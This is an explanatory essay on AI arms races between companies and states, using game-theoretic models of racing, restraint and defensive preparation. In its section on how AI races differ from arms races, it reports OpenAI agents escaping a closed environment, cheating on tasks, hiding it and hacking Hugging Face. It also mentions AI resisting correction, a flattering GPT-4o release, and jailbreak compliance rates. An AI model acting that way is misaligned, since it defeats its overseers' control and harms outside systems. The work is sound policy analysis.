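# Arms races between AI developers: one-sided restraint, rival development and defensive planning

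## What an AI race is and who is in it

An AI race is a competition in which each developer or state benefits from reaching a capability before its rivals and can move faster by spending less on safety. Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Companies and governments often say they cannot slow down because a rival would build the same technology anyway. Whether they are right depends on who the rivals are, what they expect to win, and what each would do if the other held back.

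### The company race and the state race

The AI race consists of two overlapping races. Private companies compete for customers and investors, and states, mainly the United States and China, compete for economic and military power. Martin (2026), in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, puts four American companies at the top: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. As of December 2026, the first three have the strongest frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. The best Chinese models are some months behind. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a US government test from April, put the gap at about eight months. But China has more contenders, according to Gul (2026), who contrasts a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers with three leading American ones in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any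 single lab*.

AI systems also do a growing share of AI research. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht describes researchers who find that their models help them build better models faster and faster. A small lead in the race could then grow, because a company whose models speed up its research reaches the next model sooner, and that model may speed up the research again.

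The companies hope mostly to win money. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI development as close to a winner-take-all contest, in which the first to reach a key capability gets a disproportionate share of the reward. Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing stock market listings at valuations above a trillion dollars. Martin points out that investors punish talk of delay. AI stocks fell in the week the companies' leaders called for a slowdown.

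*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the hope among states that the first to build AGI could go on to dominate the world, perhaps because AGI would quickly produce systems far more capable than any human. President Trump has expressed a similar view: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI first.

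The prize may be smaller than this. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach each milestone too close together for whoever is first to reshape the international order. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence almost entirely to people and firms connected with the United States. Chinese companies plainly do compete for users and technical standing, and DW describes how, short of the best chips, they have released dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology. Even mistaken beliefs can drive a race, though, and Rendall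 and colleagues warn that China may start racing towards superintelligence if it comes to think that the United States already is.

The two races also differ in who could stop them. A government can set a rule for every company in its country and punish those that break it, but no authority can do that to the United States and China. A binding slowdown for every American developer would therefore end much of the race between companies but not the race between states. When American executives called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Singer thinks this position could change if Chinese companies find dangerous behaviour in their own models.

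### Why speed can cost safety

Testing a model, securing it against thieves and working out why it misbehaves all take time. Rendall and colleagues hold that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A race shortens the time available for safety research and draws people and money away from it. It also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for rivals to share what they learn about the dangers.

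There are already signs that competition leads AI companies to take less care over safety. Miles Brundage, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, reports that by 2025 companies gave outsiders between a few days and a few weeks to test a model before its release. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held a finished model back for many months. Better testing may explain part of the change, but Brundage replies that it should also have caught more faults before release, and companies kept releasing models with faults that they knew of or could easily have found. His example is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users so much that the company withdrew it. This evidence is only suggestive, and the companies' own safety policies are better evidence. Brundage found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each reserved the right to relax their safeguards if others did so first.

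Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, takes nearly the opposite view of speed. Kreps thinks the dangerous period is the long stretch before AGI, when states do not know how far their rivals have got and may misjudge them. A quick and open advance would shorten that period. But the argument depends on openness as much as speed, because a fast race run in secret would leave rivals guessing about bigger changes with less time to think. Kreps concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays closed may put itself at a disadvantage. Competition therefore discourages the openness that the argument requires.

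### Two games and a hockey helmet

Game theory studies situations in which the result of one player's choice depends on what the other players choose. In the 1950s and 1960s, for example, most professional ice hockey players went without helmets, although they knew the risk. When they voted in secret, they almost always favoured a helmet rule, according to a Taipei Times column (2005) on Thomas Schelling, the economist who made the puzzle famous. Schelling argued that winning depends on relative performance. A bareheaded player sees and hears a little better, which helps his team, but once the opponents take their helmets off too, the advantage is gone and everyone is more likely to get hurt.

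EconPort's *Why do hockey players support helmet rules* models this as a game between two teams, each of which ranks the four possible outcomes. The table gives one team's ranking, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), in two versions of the game. The other team's ranking is the same with the roles reversed.

| What the two teams do | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| We go bareheaded, they wear helmets | 1 | 2 |
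| Both wear helmets | 2 | 1 |
| Both go bareheaded | 3 | 3 |
| We wear helmets, they go bareheaded | 4 | 4 |

Two teams deciding whether to wear helmets can face a prisoner's dilemma. If the other team wears helmets, we get our first choice by going without them and our second by wearing them. If the other team goes bareheaded, we get our third choice by going bareheaded too and our fourth by wearing helmets. Both teams therefore go bareheaded and get their third choice, when they could have had their second. An AI race has this form if each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) ranks the payoffs as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to exploit the other side, R the reward for cooperating together, P the punishment when both refuse, and S the "sucker" payoff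 for cooperating alone. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, first tried such a game on colleagues in 1950.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. The prisoner's dilemma has exactly one, in which neither team wears helmets. Both teams wearing helmets is not an equilibrium, because either team could gain by taking its helmets off.

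The coordination game swaps the top two outcomes in each team's ranking and keeps the rest in the same order. Each team now likes it best when both wear helmets, and goes without only for fear that the other will. This game has two equilibria, one with helmets and one without, and which one the teams reach depends on what each expects of the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the textbook version, in which two hunters can catch a deer if both keep hunting it, while either can catch a hare alone. EconPort quotes a 1960s hockey player who seems to have been in a game of this kind. He said he went without a helmet "because the other guys don't", and he thought nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. The league did so for new players from the 1979–80 season.

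A rule works in both games. In the coordination game, it only has to assure each side that the other will comply. In the prisoner's dilemma, it also has to carry a penalty, because a team that is certain its opponents will wear helmets has even more reason to take off its own.

The distinction bears on how AI companies describe their own position. Martin writes that they see a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. But if that assurance would be enough to make them slow down, they are in a coordination game. Leicht's remark that most developers would rather catch up on safety before speeding up again also suggests a coordination game. Such statements are weak evidence, because a company that secretly preferred to race alone would have every reason to say the same thing.

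### The security dilemma

States can slide into a race even when none of them wants to attack. The standard account is Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A person who fears burglars can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours, but a state often can't protect itself without making other states less safe. Those states respond with measures of their own, and the first state then feels less safe than when it began.

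Jervis's example is the naval rivalry before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. Germany, whose colonies and trade were exposed to it, built a powerful navy, which Britain believed could only be meant for attack. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring British troops closer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right, because the German navy was aimed at Britain but the British overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

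According to *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. AI fits the second condition poorly. Vaynman and Volpe describe military and civilian AI as virtually indistinguishable, and Kreps adds that the progress that matters is in datasets, private code and computing clusters, where a rival cannot count it as it would count missiles. The evidence on the first condition is mixed. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calls the balance between attack and defence unsettled, and notes that cheap drones and dense sensors in Ukraine have arguably helped the defender.

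### How an AI race differs from an arms race

That paper also questions whether "AI arms race" is the right label, and AI development does differ from the nuclear arms race in several ways. One is that private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's concern that companies competing to be first may give too little weight to the national interest. A government that wants restraint therefore has to persuade or compel companies whose plans it does not control.

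Unlike nuclear warheads, AI models also earn money from businesses and the public. A developer that stops therefore gives up revenue as well as its position in the race, whereas a state that builds fewer warheads saves money. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI equipment and buildings could reach 2.5% of US output in 2027, which gives the government a stake in the companies' commercial success.

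An AI race also differs from a missile race because a rival can copy what a developer builds. A trained AI model consists of numbers, called weights, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. Brundage cites RAND research that estimated frontier companies were years away from reliably stopping a sophisticated state from stealing their weights. If that is still true, a developer that races to stay ahead may also be advancing its rival, which could steal the models it builds.

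The last difference is that a weapon mainly endangers the enemy, whereas advanced AI may harm whoever builds it. One way this could happen is through loss of control, when the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct, limit or stop it. Even a system that isn't hostile may pursue a goal its developers did not intend, and resist correction because it would interfere with that goal. In a limited case in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke out of a closed environment to cheat on their assignments and hid what they were doing. By Martin's account, they hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had effectively lost control of them.

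Rendall and colleagues add loss of control to the two dangers familiar from earlier arms races, being overtaken and starting a war. The probability of a severe loss of control is disputed. Even a moderate probability changes the games above, because "winning" may then be worth less than in the table, and a rival's disaster may also harm others.

### Hold back, slow the rival, or prepare

A developer or state that worries about a rival's progress can limit its own AI work. This restraint is one-sided if rivals have no matching limit, and mutual if rivals keep a limit together, by agreement or because each expects the other to keep it. Either kind may mean a full stop or only pacing, which is deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than possible. Several companies tried brief slowdowns in 2026. The main objection to restraint without full participation, as Leicht states it, is that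 almost as much risk remains if a single major developer defects.

It can also try to slow the rival by reaching an agreement with it, denying it advanced chips, or threatening sabotage. Chip controls and threats are subject to the security dilemma, because the rival will probably see them as an attempt to hold it down.

Or it can prepare for what the rival may release, with measures that reduce the harm from a dangerous AI system whoever built it. That includes an uncontrolled AI system, one acting outside anyone's effective control, whether it escaped or somebody released it on purpose. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, observes that many measures that make a country more resilient pose little or no threat to anyone else. He is writing about attacks on AI projects, but the point also applies to escaped systems.

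Preparation may even make restraint easier. Jervis argued that the fear of being exploited (rank 4 in the table) is the main cause of the security dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign of danger. Opponents of a crash programme to build the American hydrogen bomb reasoned this way. They believed the United States had enough margin to stay safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a time, while the programme's supporters expected catastrophe in that case. Resilience also costs money and reduces efficiency, and Mueller expects private companies to resist paying for it unless someone convinces them that they need it.

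## Why each side speeds up: models of a single choice

The helmet table ranks the outcomes but doesn't give their sizes. Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game depends on what the winner gains, what the loser still gets, how much cutting corners improves the odds of winning, and how bad an accident would be. Several researchers have built mathematical models that put numbers on these quantities. In the simplest, each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. Rivals who choose repeatedly can also punish one another, but a single choice is enough to show where the pressure to speed up comes from.

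### Winning by skipping precautions

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as planned, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The losers never finish, so their precautions make no difference.

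Each team also has a level of enmity, which is how much it minds a rival winning. A team values its own successful AI at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety level slightly becomes a little more likely to win, which matters more to it if its enmity is high. But it also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. A team with one rival would have won anyway half the time. A team with four rivals would have won anyway only one time in five, so the extra danger costs it less. The gain and the loss balance when

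safety level = μ ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

Here μ is the width of the range of capabilities. When μ is large, teams differ a lot in capability, and skimping on safety rarely changes who wins. If the formula gives 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

The table uses the paper's formulas to give the probability of a disaster in a race with μ = 2. The figures illustrate the direction of change and are not forecasts.

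| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk. More surprisingly, so does more information. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by skimping on safety, and if all the teams are weak, a reckless one wins. When every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it has to keep its precautions low enough that the runner-up gains nothing by trying to overtake it. Its safety level then equals its lead over the runner-up divided by its enmity, so a team far ahead can take full precautions and still win, while one with a rival just behind it can take almost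 none.

There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and μ is large, adding teams can lower the risk, because it becomes less likely that every team is weak. If enmity and μ are both low, a race can be safer when all capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own.

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck, so a state with a lower score sometimes wins. They call a race decisive if a small advantage almost guarantees victory. In an indecisive race, states have little reason to give up safety for speed. Making capabilities public can help in such a race, because a state that learns it is far behind may stop competing. In a highly decisive race, the greater danger is that two states learn they are close and both abandon their precautions.

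In their historical examples, secrecy sped up the missile race and openness sped up the space race. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own in a hurry. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviets had 4. In the space race, President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority until the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed how well the Soviets were doing.

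Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race is probably decisive when its participants feel sure how to make progress. AI companies increasingly write as if they are sure. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes models as improving predictably with more computing power and data. If that confidence is justified, Kreps's proposal for a quick and open advance has a drawback, because openness would also let close rivals see exactly how close they are.

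### RAND's model of two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the choice to two speeds. Each of two countries develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that gives risk a lower priority. Holding back in this model therefore means carrying on with normal care, and neither country stops. Exactly one of them gets to AGI first. Four quantities decide what happens:

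- **A** is what the first country to build AGI receives.
- **B** is what the second country receives, for example by adopting the technology later.
- **c** is a cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.
- **x** is the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats one that accelerates. It is below one half.

Two countries that go at the same pace each have an even chance of being first. Suppose being first is worth A = 100, being second is worth B = 20, and a country that holds back while the other races has a chance x = 0.3 of being first. If both hold back, each can expect half of 100 plus half of 20, which is 60. If only one races, it wins 70% of the time and can expect 76, less the cost c, while the other can expect 44, also less c.

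| What the two countries do | Our expected payoff | If c = 10 | If c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| We race, they hold back | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 66 | 51 |
| We hold back, they race | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 34 | 19 |
| Both race | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 35 |

With c = 10, this is a prisoner's dilemma. We do better by racing whether they hold back (66 against 60) or race (50 against 34). The same is true for them, so both countries race and get 50, although each would get 60 if both held back.

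With c = 25, a country no longer gains by racing when its rival holds back (it gets 51, compared with 60 for holding back), but it still gains by racing when its rival races (35, compared with 19). The countries are now in a coordination game, where they can settle on both holding back, for 60 each, or both racing, for 35 each.

The threshold between the two cases is c = (0.5 − x)(A − B), where c is the shared cost. A country that races alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7, and winning is worth 80 more than losing, so racing gains it 0.2 × 80 = 16. If c is below 16, racing is better whatever the other country does, but if c is above 16, mutual restraint can last. The same formula gives other ways out of the dilemma. If cutting corners hardly helped, with x at 0.45, racing alone would gain only 4, and a cost of 10 would be enough to support restraint. If the country that finished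 second could easily copy the winner, A and B would be close together and racing would gain little.

Both countries also have to agree about the danger. Suppose the United States puts c at 25 and China puts it at 10. China races whatever the United States does. The United States would have held back if China had, but against a racing China it gets 35 by racing and 19 by holding back, so it races too. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and conclude that cooperation needs a shared view of the danger and ways to check what the other side is doing.

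### How much danger one side can remove

In the two rows of the table where the other country races, we do 16 better by racing too, whether c is 10 or 25. The gain would be the same for any c, because we bear c in full either way. Companies and governments make this argument when they say that they cannot slow down because a rival will create the danger anyway, and that holding back would only lose them the prize.

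The argument holds if the assumption about c is right. In RAND's model, both countries suffer the full harm c as soon as one accelerates, even if the careful country reaches AGI first. Abraham and colleagues list this among their simplifications and note that the game would change if two racing countries created more danger than one.

Suppose the loss is 25 if one country races and 50 if both do. Against a rival that races, we now get 19 by holding back and 10 by racing. Holding back is better whatever the rival does. In general, holding back against a racing rival is better if our racing would add more than 16 to the loss.

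A smaller increase can produce a different game. If the cost is 10 with one racer and 30 with two, racing alone still beats mutual restraint (66 against 60), but holding back against a racer beats joining in (34 against 30). Each country wants to race only if the other does not. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Abraham and colleagues regard chicken as unrealistic for AGI because, under their assumptions, it requires oddities such as an accident that benefits everyone. But if the danger grows with the number of racers, chicken can arise without such oddities. The game is still worrying because each side gains by convincing the other that it will never swerve.

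The assumption that fits AI depends on the kind of harm. If two reckless projects each had an independent 10% chance of losing control of their system, the combined risk would be 19%. Restraint by one side would lower it to 10%, removing almost half the danger. Misuse may be closer to RAND's assumption, because one carelessly released set of model weights can be enough to give many people a dangerous ability, and a second release adds less.

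Danger may also depend on who wins, as it does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose both countries bear the cost only if a country that accelerated gets to AGI first. A country that holds back against a racer still wins 30% of the time, and in those cases nobody bears the cost. If c is above about 53, avoiding the cost in those cases is worth more than the prize the country gives up, so holding back is the better reply. At c = 60, for example, it can expect 2 by holding back and 0 by racing, both far below the 60 it would get from mutual restraint.

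Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a fuller model on this idea. Each of two countries chooses whether to race to superintelligence or to pause for as much safety as possible. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. In the winner-takes-all version, winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and catastrophe is worth minus C, where C can be arbitrarily large.

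In the paper's model, two equal countries are fairly sure how to build superintelligence. Each prefers to pause if its rival pauses once C is above about 1.6, and to pause even if its rival races once C is above about 8.9. Between these thresholds the countries are in a coordination game, and below 1.6 they race. A government that considered catastrophe ten times as bad as winning was good would therefore pause without any promise from the other side. If the countries are less sure how to build superintelligence, sprinting is less certain to win, and in one such case the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

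A clear lead changes these figures a great deal. A leader that would win 88% of the time if both countries behaved alike prefers to pause, even against a racing rival, once C is above about 1.4. The follower joins the pause only once C is above about 3.6, because it has less to lose by racing. Between those values the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Above about 3.6 both countries pause, and neither has to trust the other. The leader is better placed to pause first than either of two equal rivals.

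These results depend on the pausing country still being able to win. In the even race above, a country that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of finishing first. If pausing took it out of the race, the racing rival would always win, the pause would not reduce the danger, and racing would again be the better reply at any value of C. Roussel and colleagues also assume that the race ends as soon as one country succeeds. In practice, a reckless loser may carry on and build its own system.

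Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both states take fewer precautions when the loser's tests are dangerous too. Each state's precautions reduce only part of the total danger, so each has less reason to take them. A developer that holds back alone is in a similar position, because it gains less safety by slowing down when more of the danger comes from others.

### How much is there to win?

None of these researchers has measured A, B or c. They infer the values from what they expect AI to do, and they disagree most deeply about those expectations.

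Anthropic puts great weight on the dangers of coming second to China. *2028* says that authoritarian rule has long been limited by its need for large numbers of people to watch and punish the population, and that powerful AI removes this limit. It also predicts that governments will put new AI abilities to military use within weeks. Its example of an early advantage is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. Anthropic gave selected partners access in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, China's government could have used it against American infrastructure.

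In RAND's terms, Anthropic's argument implies a lower B. Abraham and colleagues assume that the country that comes second still gets something of value, but a country that expects to be subjugated if it comes second would put B below zero. If B is −40, while A stays at 100 and x at 0.3, a country gains 28 by racing alone instead of 16. A shared cost of 25, which supported mutual restraint before, is then too small to do so.

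Anthropic's second argument is that if Chinese companies catch up with American ones, companies in both countries will release products sooner and governments will hesitate to regulate them. It wants the United States to extend its lead to between 12 and 24 months by 2028, mainly through tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this in part, since the most capable team's precautions grow with its margin over the runner-up. But they also shrink as enmity grows, so a policy that doubled both the lead and the enmity would leave the leader's precautions unchanged. A larger lead also lets the leader take precautions with less risk to its position, but doesn't guarantee that it will take them.

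Anthropic also has a commercial interest in policies that hold back its Chinese competitors. Its evidence that a Chinese lead would be less safe is more specific than its account of what the winner would gain. In one government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for American models. Only three of thirteen leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025. If the danger of the race depends on how careful the winner is, the more careful side has a reason to want to win, but only as long as racing does not make it equally careless.

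In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing make a race self-defeating. They grant that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. But a government that saw its rival about to gain such an advantage would have reason to attack first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres. If the leading country lost control of a system that could defeat every army, it would be defenceless too. Even a system that stayed under control would give the few people who ran it power over their fellow citizens, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

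Secrecy does not solve the problem, because the race produces no lead if the rival can steal the work, and force becomes more tempting if it cannot. Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments are in a "trust dilemma", their term for the coordination game.

They also explain why a government might race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and it regards China losing control and China coming to dominate as equally bad. A government that cares above all about the country's survival will build, because 10% is less than 20%. But the 20% depends partly on what the United States does, and an agreement that brought it below 10% would reverse the decision.

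The argument's weak point is that a more powerful technology raises the prize as well as the danger. If A − B and c both grow tenfold, the game doesn't change, so the argument works only if the danger grows faster than the prize. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think it might. A sudden leap in ability would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it, and victory would be worth less than A if the country lost its democracy in the process. Their reply is less convincing to someone who expects a lead in AI to be valuable but not decisive. Anthropic partly takes that view. It rejects the word "race" because the word implies a finish line, and it expects a continuing contest for advantage.

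*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether winning the race would let a country dominate its rivals. A country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. A decisive win requires a wide gap, but followers can keep it narrow by copying models or stealing their weights, and a desperate follower can sabotage the leader's data centres. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, could open a wide gap quickly. Yet the same speed would make it harder for anyone to stay in control of the AI, and a country that lost control would not dominate its rivals.

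They present the argument as a series of payoff tables in which only the order of the numbers matters. The first is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both show restraint, 2 if both race and 0 for showing restraint alone. The risk of catastrophe lowers the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. Doubts about a decisive advantage then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint.

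These changes weaken the case for racing but don't overturn it. With the final numbers, racing is still never worse for a country than holding back, and it is better if the rival races (1 against 0). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore also rely on the claim that a country's choice affects its rival's. A country that races persuades others that they must race too, while one that holds back can still use agreements or deterrence to restrain them. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever the country does. They consider that certainty unrealistic, and they argue that the world was not yet in a full race to AGI in 2025. A company that says a rival would carry on regardless is, however, claiming that certainty.

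Roussel and colleagues go further by modelling cases in which pausing is right even against a rival that is certain to race. They take their 15% risk of catastrophe from surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control at 10% or more. They also cite opinion polls, open letters and new government safety institutes as signs that people increasingly see the potential harm as severe. This is weak evidence of what governments would sacrifice. A public that worries about AI may still want its own country to lead, and Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium seems limited at present. Dung also co-wrote the paper, and two of the other authors are at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The case against racing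 therefore has less independent support than the number of papers suggests.

The debate would be easier to settle if people argued about one quantity at a time. Anthropic and its critics agree that a close race is dangerous, but they disagree about how much worse it is to be second and whether pursuing a lead brings safety or provokes rivals.

### When safer technology invites more risk

Better safety research should reduce c, but this may not make everyone better off. People sometimes take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which economists call risk compensation, and RAND's model contains a strong form of it.

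Suppose two countries are holding back in the example with c = 25, and each gets 60. Researchers then find a technique that reduces c, the loss from accelerating, to 10. A country that accelerated alone would now get 66, so both accelerate and get 50 each. Both are worse off even though the technology has become safer. A smaller improvement can do even more damage. If c falls from 17 to 15, it drops below the threshold of 16, so both countries accelerate and each gets 45 instead of 60.

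If the countries are already racing, however, the same fall from 25 to 10 raises each country's payoff from 35 to 50. Safety research is clearly worth having in a race that nobody can stop, and it can do harm only where fear of an accident keeps the rivals from racing. A finding that made careful development faster, without making careless development any safer, would avoid this problem by raising x.

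Hostility and relative capability also affect whether a country will deploy an unsafe technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states deploy a technology before they have learned to minimise its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not deploy the risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. The paper contrasts this with highly hostile rivals. A safety technique that the leader publishes may therefore protect a follower that was going to deploy its system anyway, but encourage deployment by a follower that had been waiting because of the danger.

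### Many companies instead of two countries

A model with two countries leaves out the commercial race, in which the number of competitors can change. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed amount of money and talent is spread over more companies, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

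The model also has a critical number of companies, above which the danger is so great that a company's expected value from reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, but the companies still race. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The same reasoning makes c cancel out for RAND's two countries. It may also explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while they continue to build it, much as hockey players favoured a helmet rule while playing without helmets.

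The critical number also matters for policy. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI forward. It raises the risk if there are many companies, but can lower it if there are few, because each company can put more into safety as well as speed. A limit on computing power could therefore slow a concentrated industry but make it more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see more promise in combining measures, such as reducing the number of competitors while giving the rest enough resources to be careful.

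More competitors do not increase the danger in every model. *Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) finds that the step from one competitor to two matters most, and that each further competitor makes the players less reckless. The most reckless player also determines which levels of risk are possible in equilibrium, and all the players choose the same level even if they value the prize differently. Polborn worked on both papers, so the results differ because the models describe competition differently, not because two schools disagree. This difference is a reason to be cautious about any claim that merging companies would make AI safer. If the model in *Competitively irresponsible* is nearer the truth, who the least careful developer is matters more than how many developers there are.

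The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is more favorable to one-sided restraint than RAND's. If one company can convince the others that it will spend more on safety and move more slowly, their best response is to slow down as well. Companies in this model can adjust their speed by degrees, so each can take more care when a competitor becomes less threatening. The leader can then gain from limiting itself, because the race becomes safer.

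This works only if competitors believe the commitment. A company that can drop its limits at any moment gives them little reason to slow down. The escape clauses that Brundage found in the leading developers' safety policies protect each company from being exploited, but competitors can also see from them that the company's restraint will last only as long as their own.

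## When rivals hold back: models of choices made over time

A developer can speed up or slow down many times before anyone builds AGI, and it can react to what its rivals do. A country can therefore hold back for as long as its rival does, and threaten to race if the rival races.

Threats to punish a rival for racing fail if everyone knows when the game will end. In the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, neither side can be punished later, so both race. Because both will race in the last round anyway, threatening to do so carries no weight in the round before. Both sides therefore race in that round too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Restraint therefore depends on nobody knowing the end date. AI development meets this condition because nobody knows when AGI will arrive.

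### RAND's race in rounds

Abraham and colleagues extend their RAND model to a race of this kind. In each round, both countries choose either the baseline or the accelerated pace. With probability p, AGI does not arrive in that round and the race continues. Otherwise it arrives, and the countries get the payoffs of the one-shot game.

In the earlier example with a shared cost of 10, a country could expect 60 if both held back, 66 if it raced alone and 50 if both raced, and both countries raced when they chose only once. If they choose repeatedly, each can follow a grim trigger strategy, which means holding back until the other races and then racing for ever. If both do this and p is 0.9, a country that breaks the truce has a 10% chance that AGI arrives before its rival responds. It can expect 0.1 × 66 + 0.9 × 50 = 51.6, which is less than the 60 it gets by keeping the truce. Mutual restraint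 is now an equilibrium, although the payoffs have not changed.

The threat no longer deters cheating when AGI is close. In this example, breaking the truce pays off if the chance that AGI arrives in a given round is above 62.5%. A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice that its rival has sped up and respond. If that takes two years instead of six months, AGI is more likely to arrive before the country responds. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress that punishment works only if countries can detect cheating.

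The race also pays something along the way. In each round without AGI, a country receives an interim return: C if both hold back, D if both race, F if it races alone and E if it holds back alone. The truce is then an equilibrium if

c + (C − D) × p ÷ (1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

The left side is what a country loses by starting a race, through the shared danger and the difference in interim returns over all future rounds. The right side is what it gains before its rival responds. When AGI is many rounds away, p ÷ (1 − p) is very large (99 if p is 0.99), so the difference between C and D outweighs the other terms.

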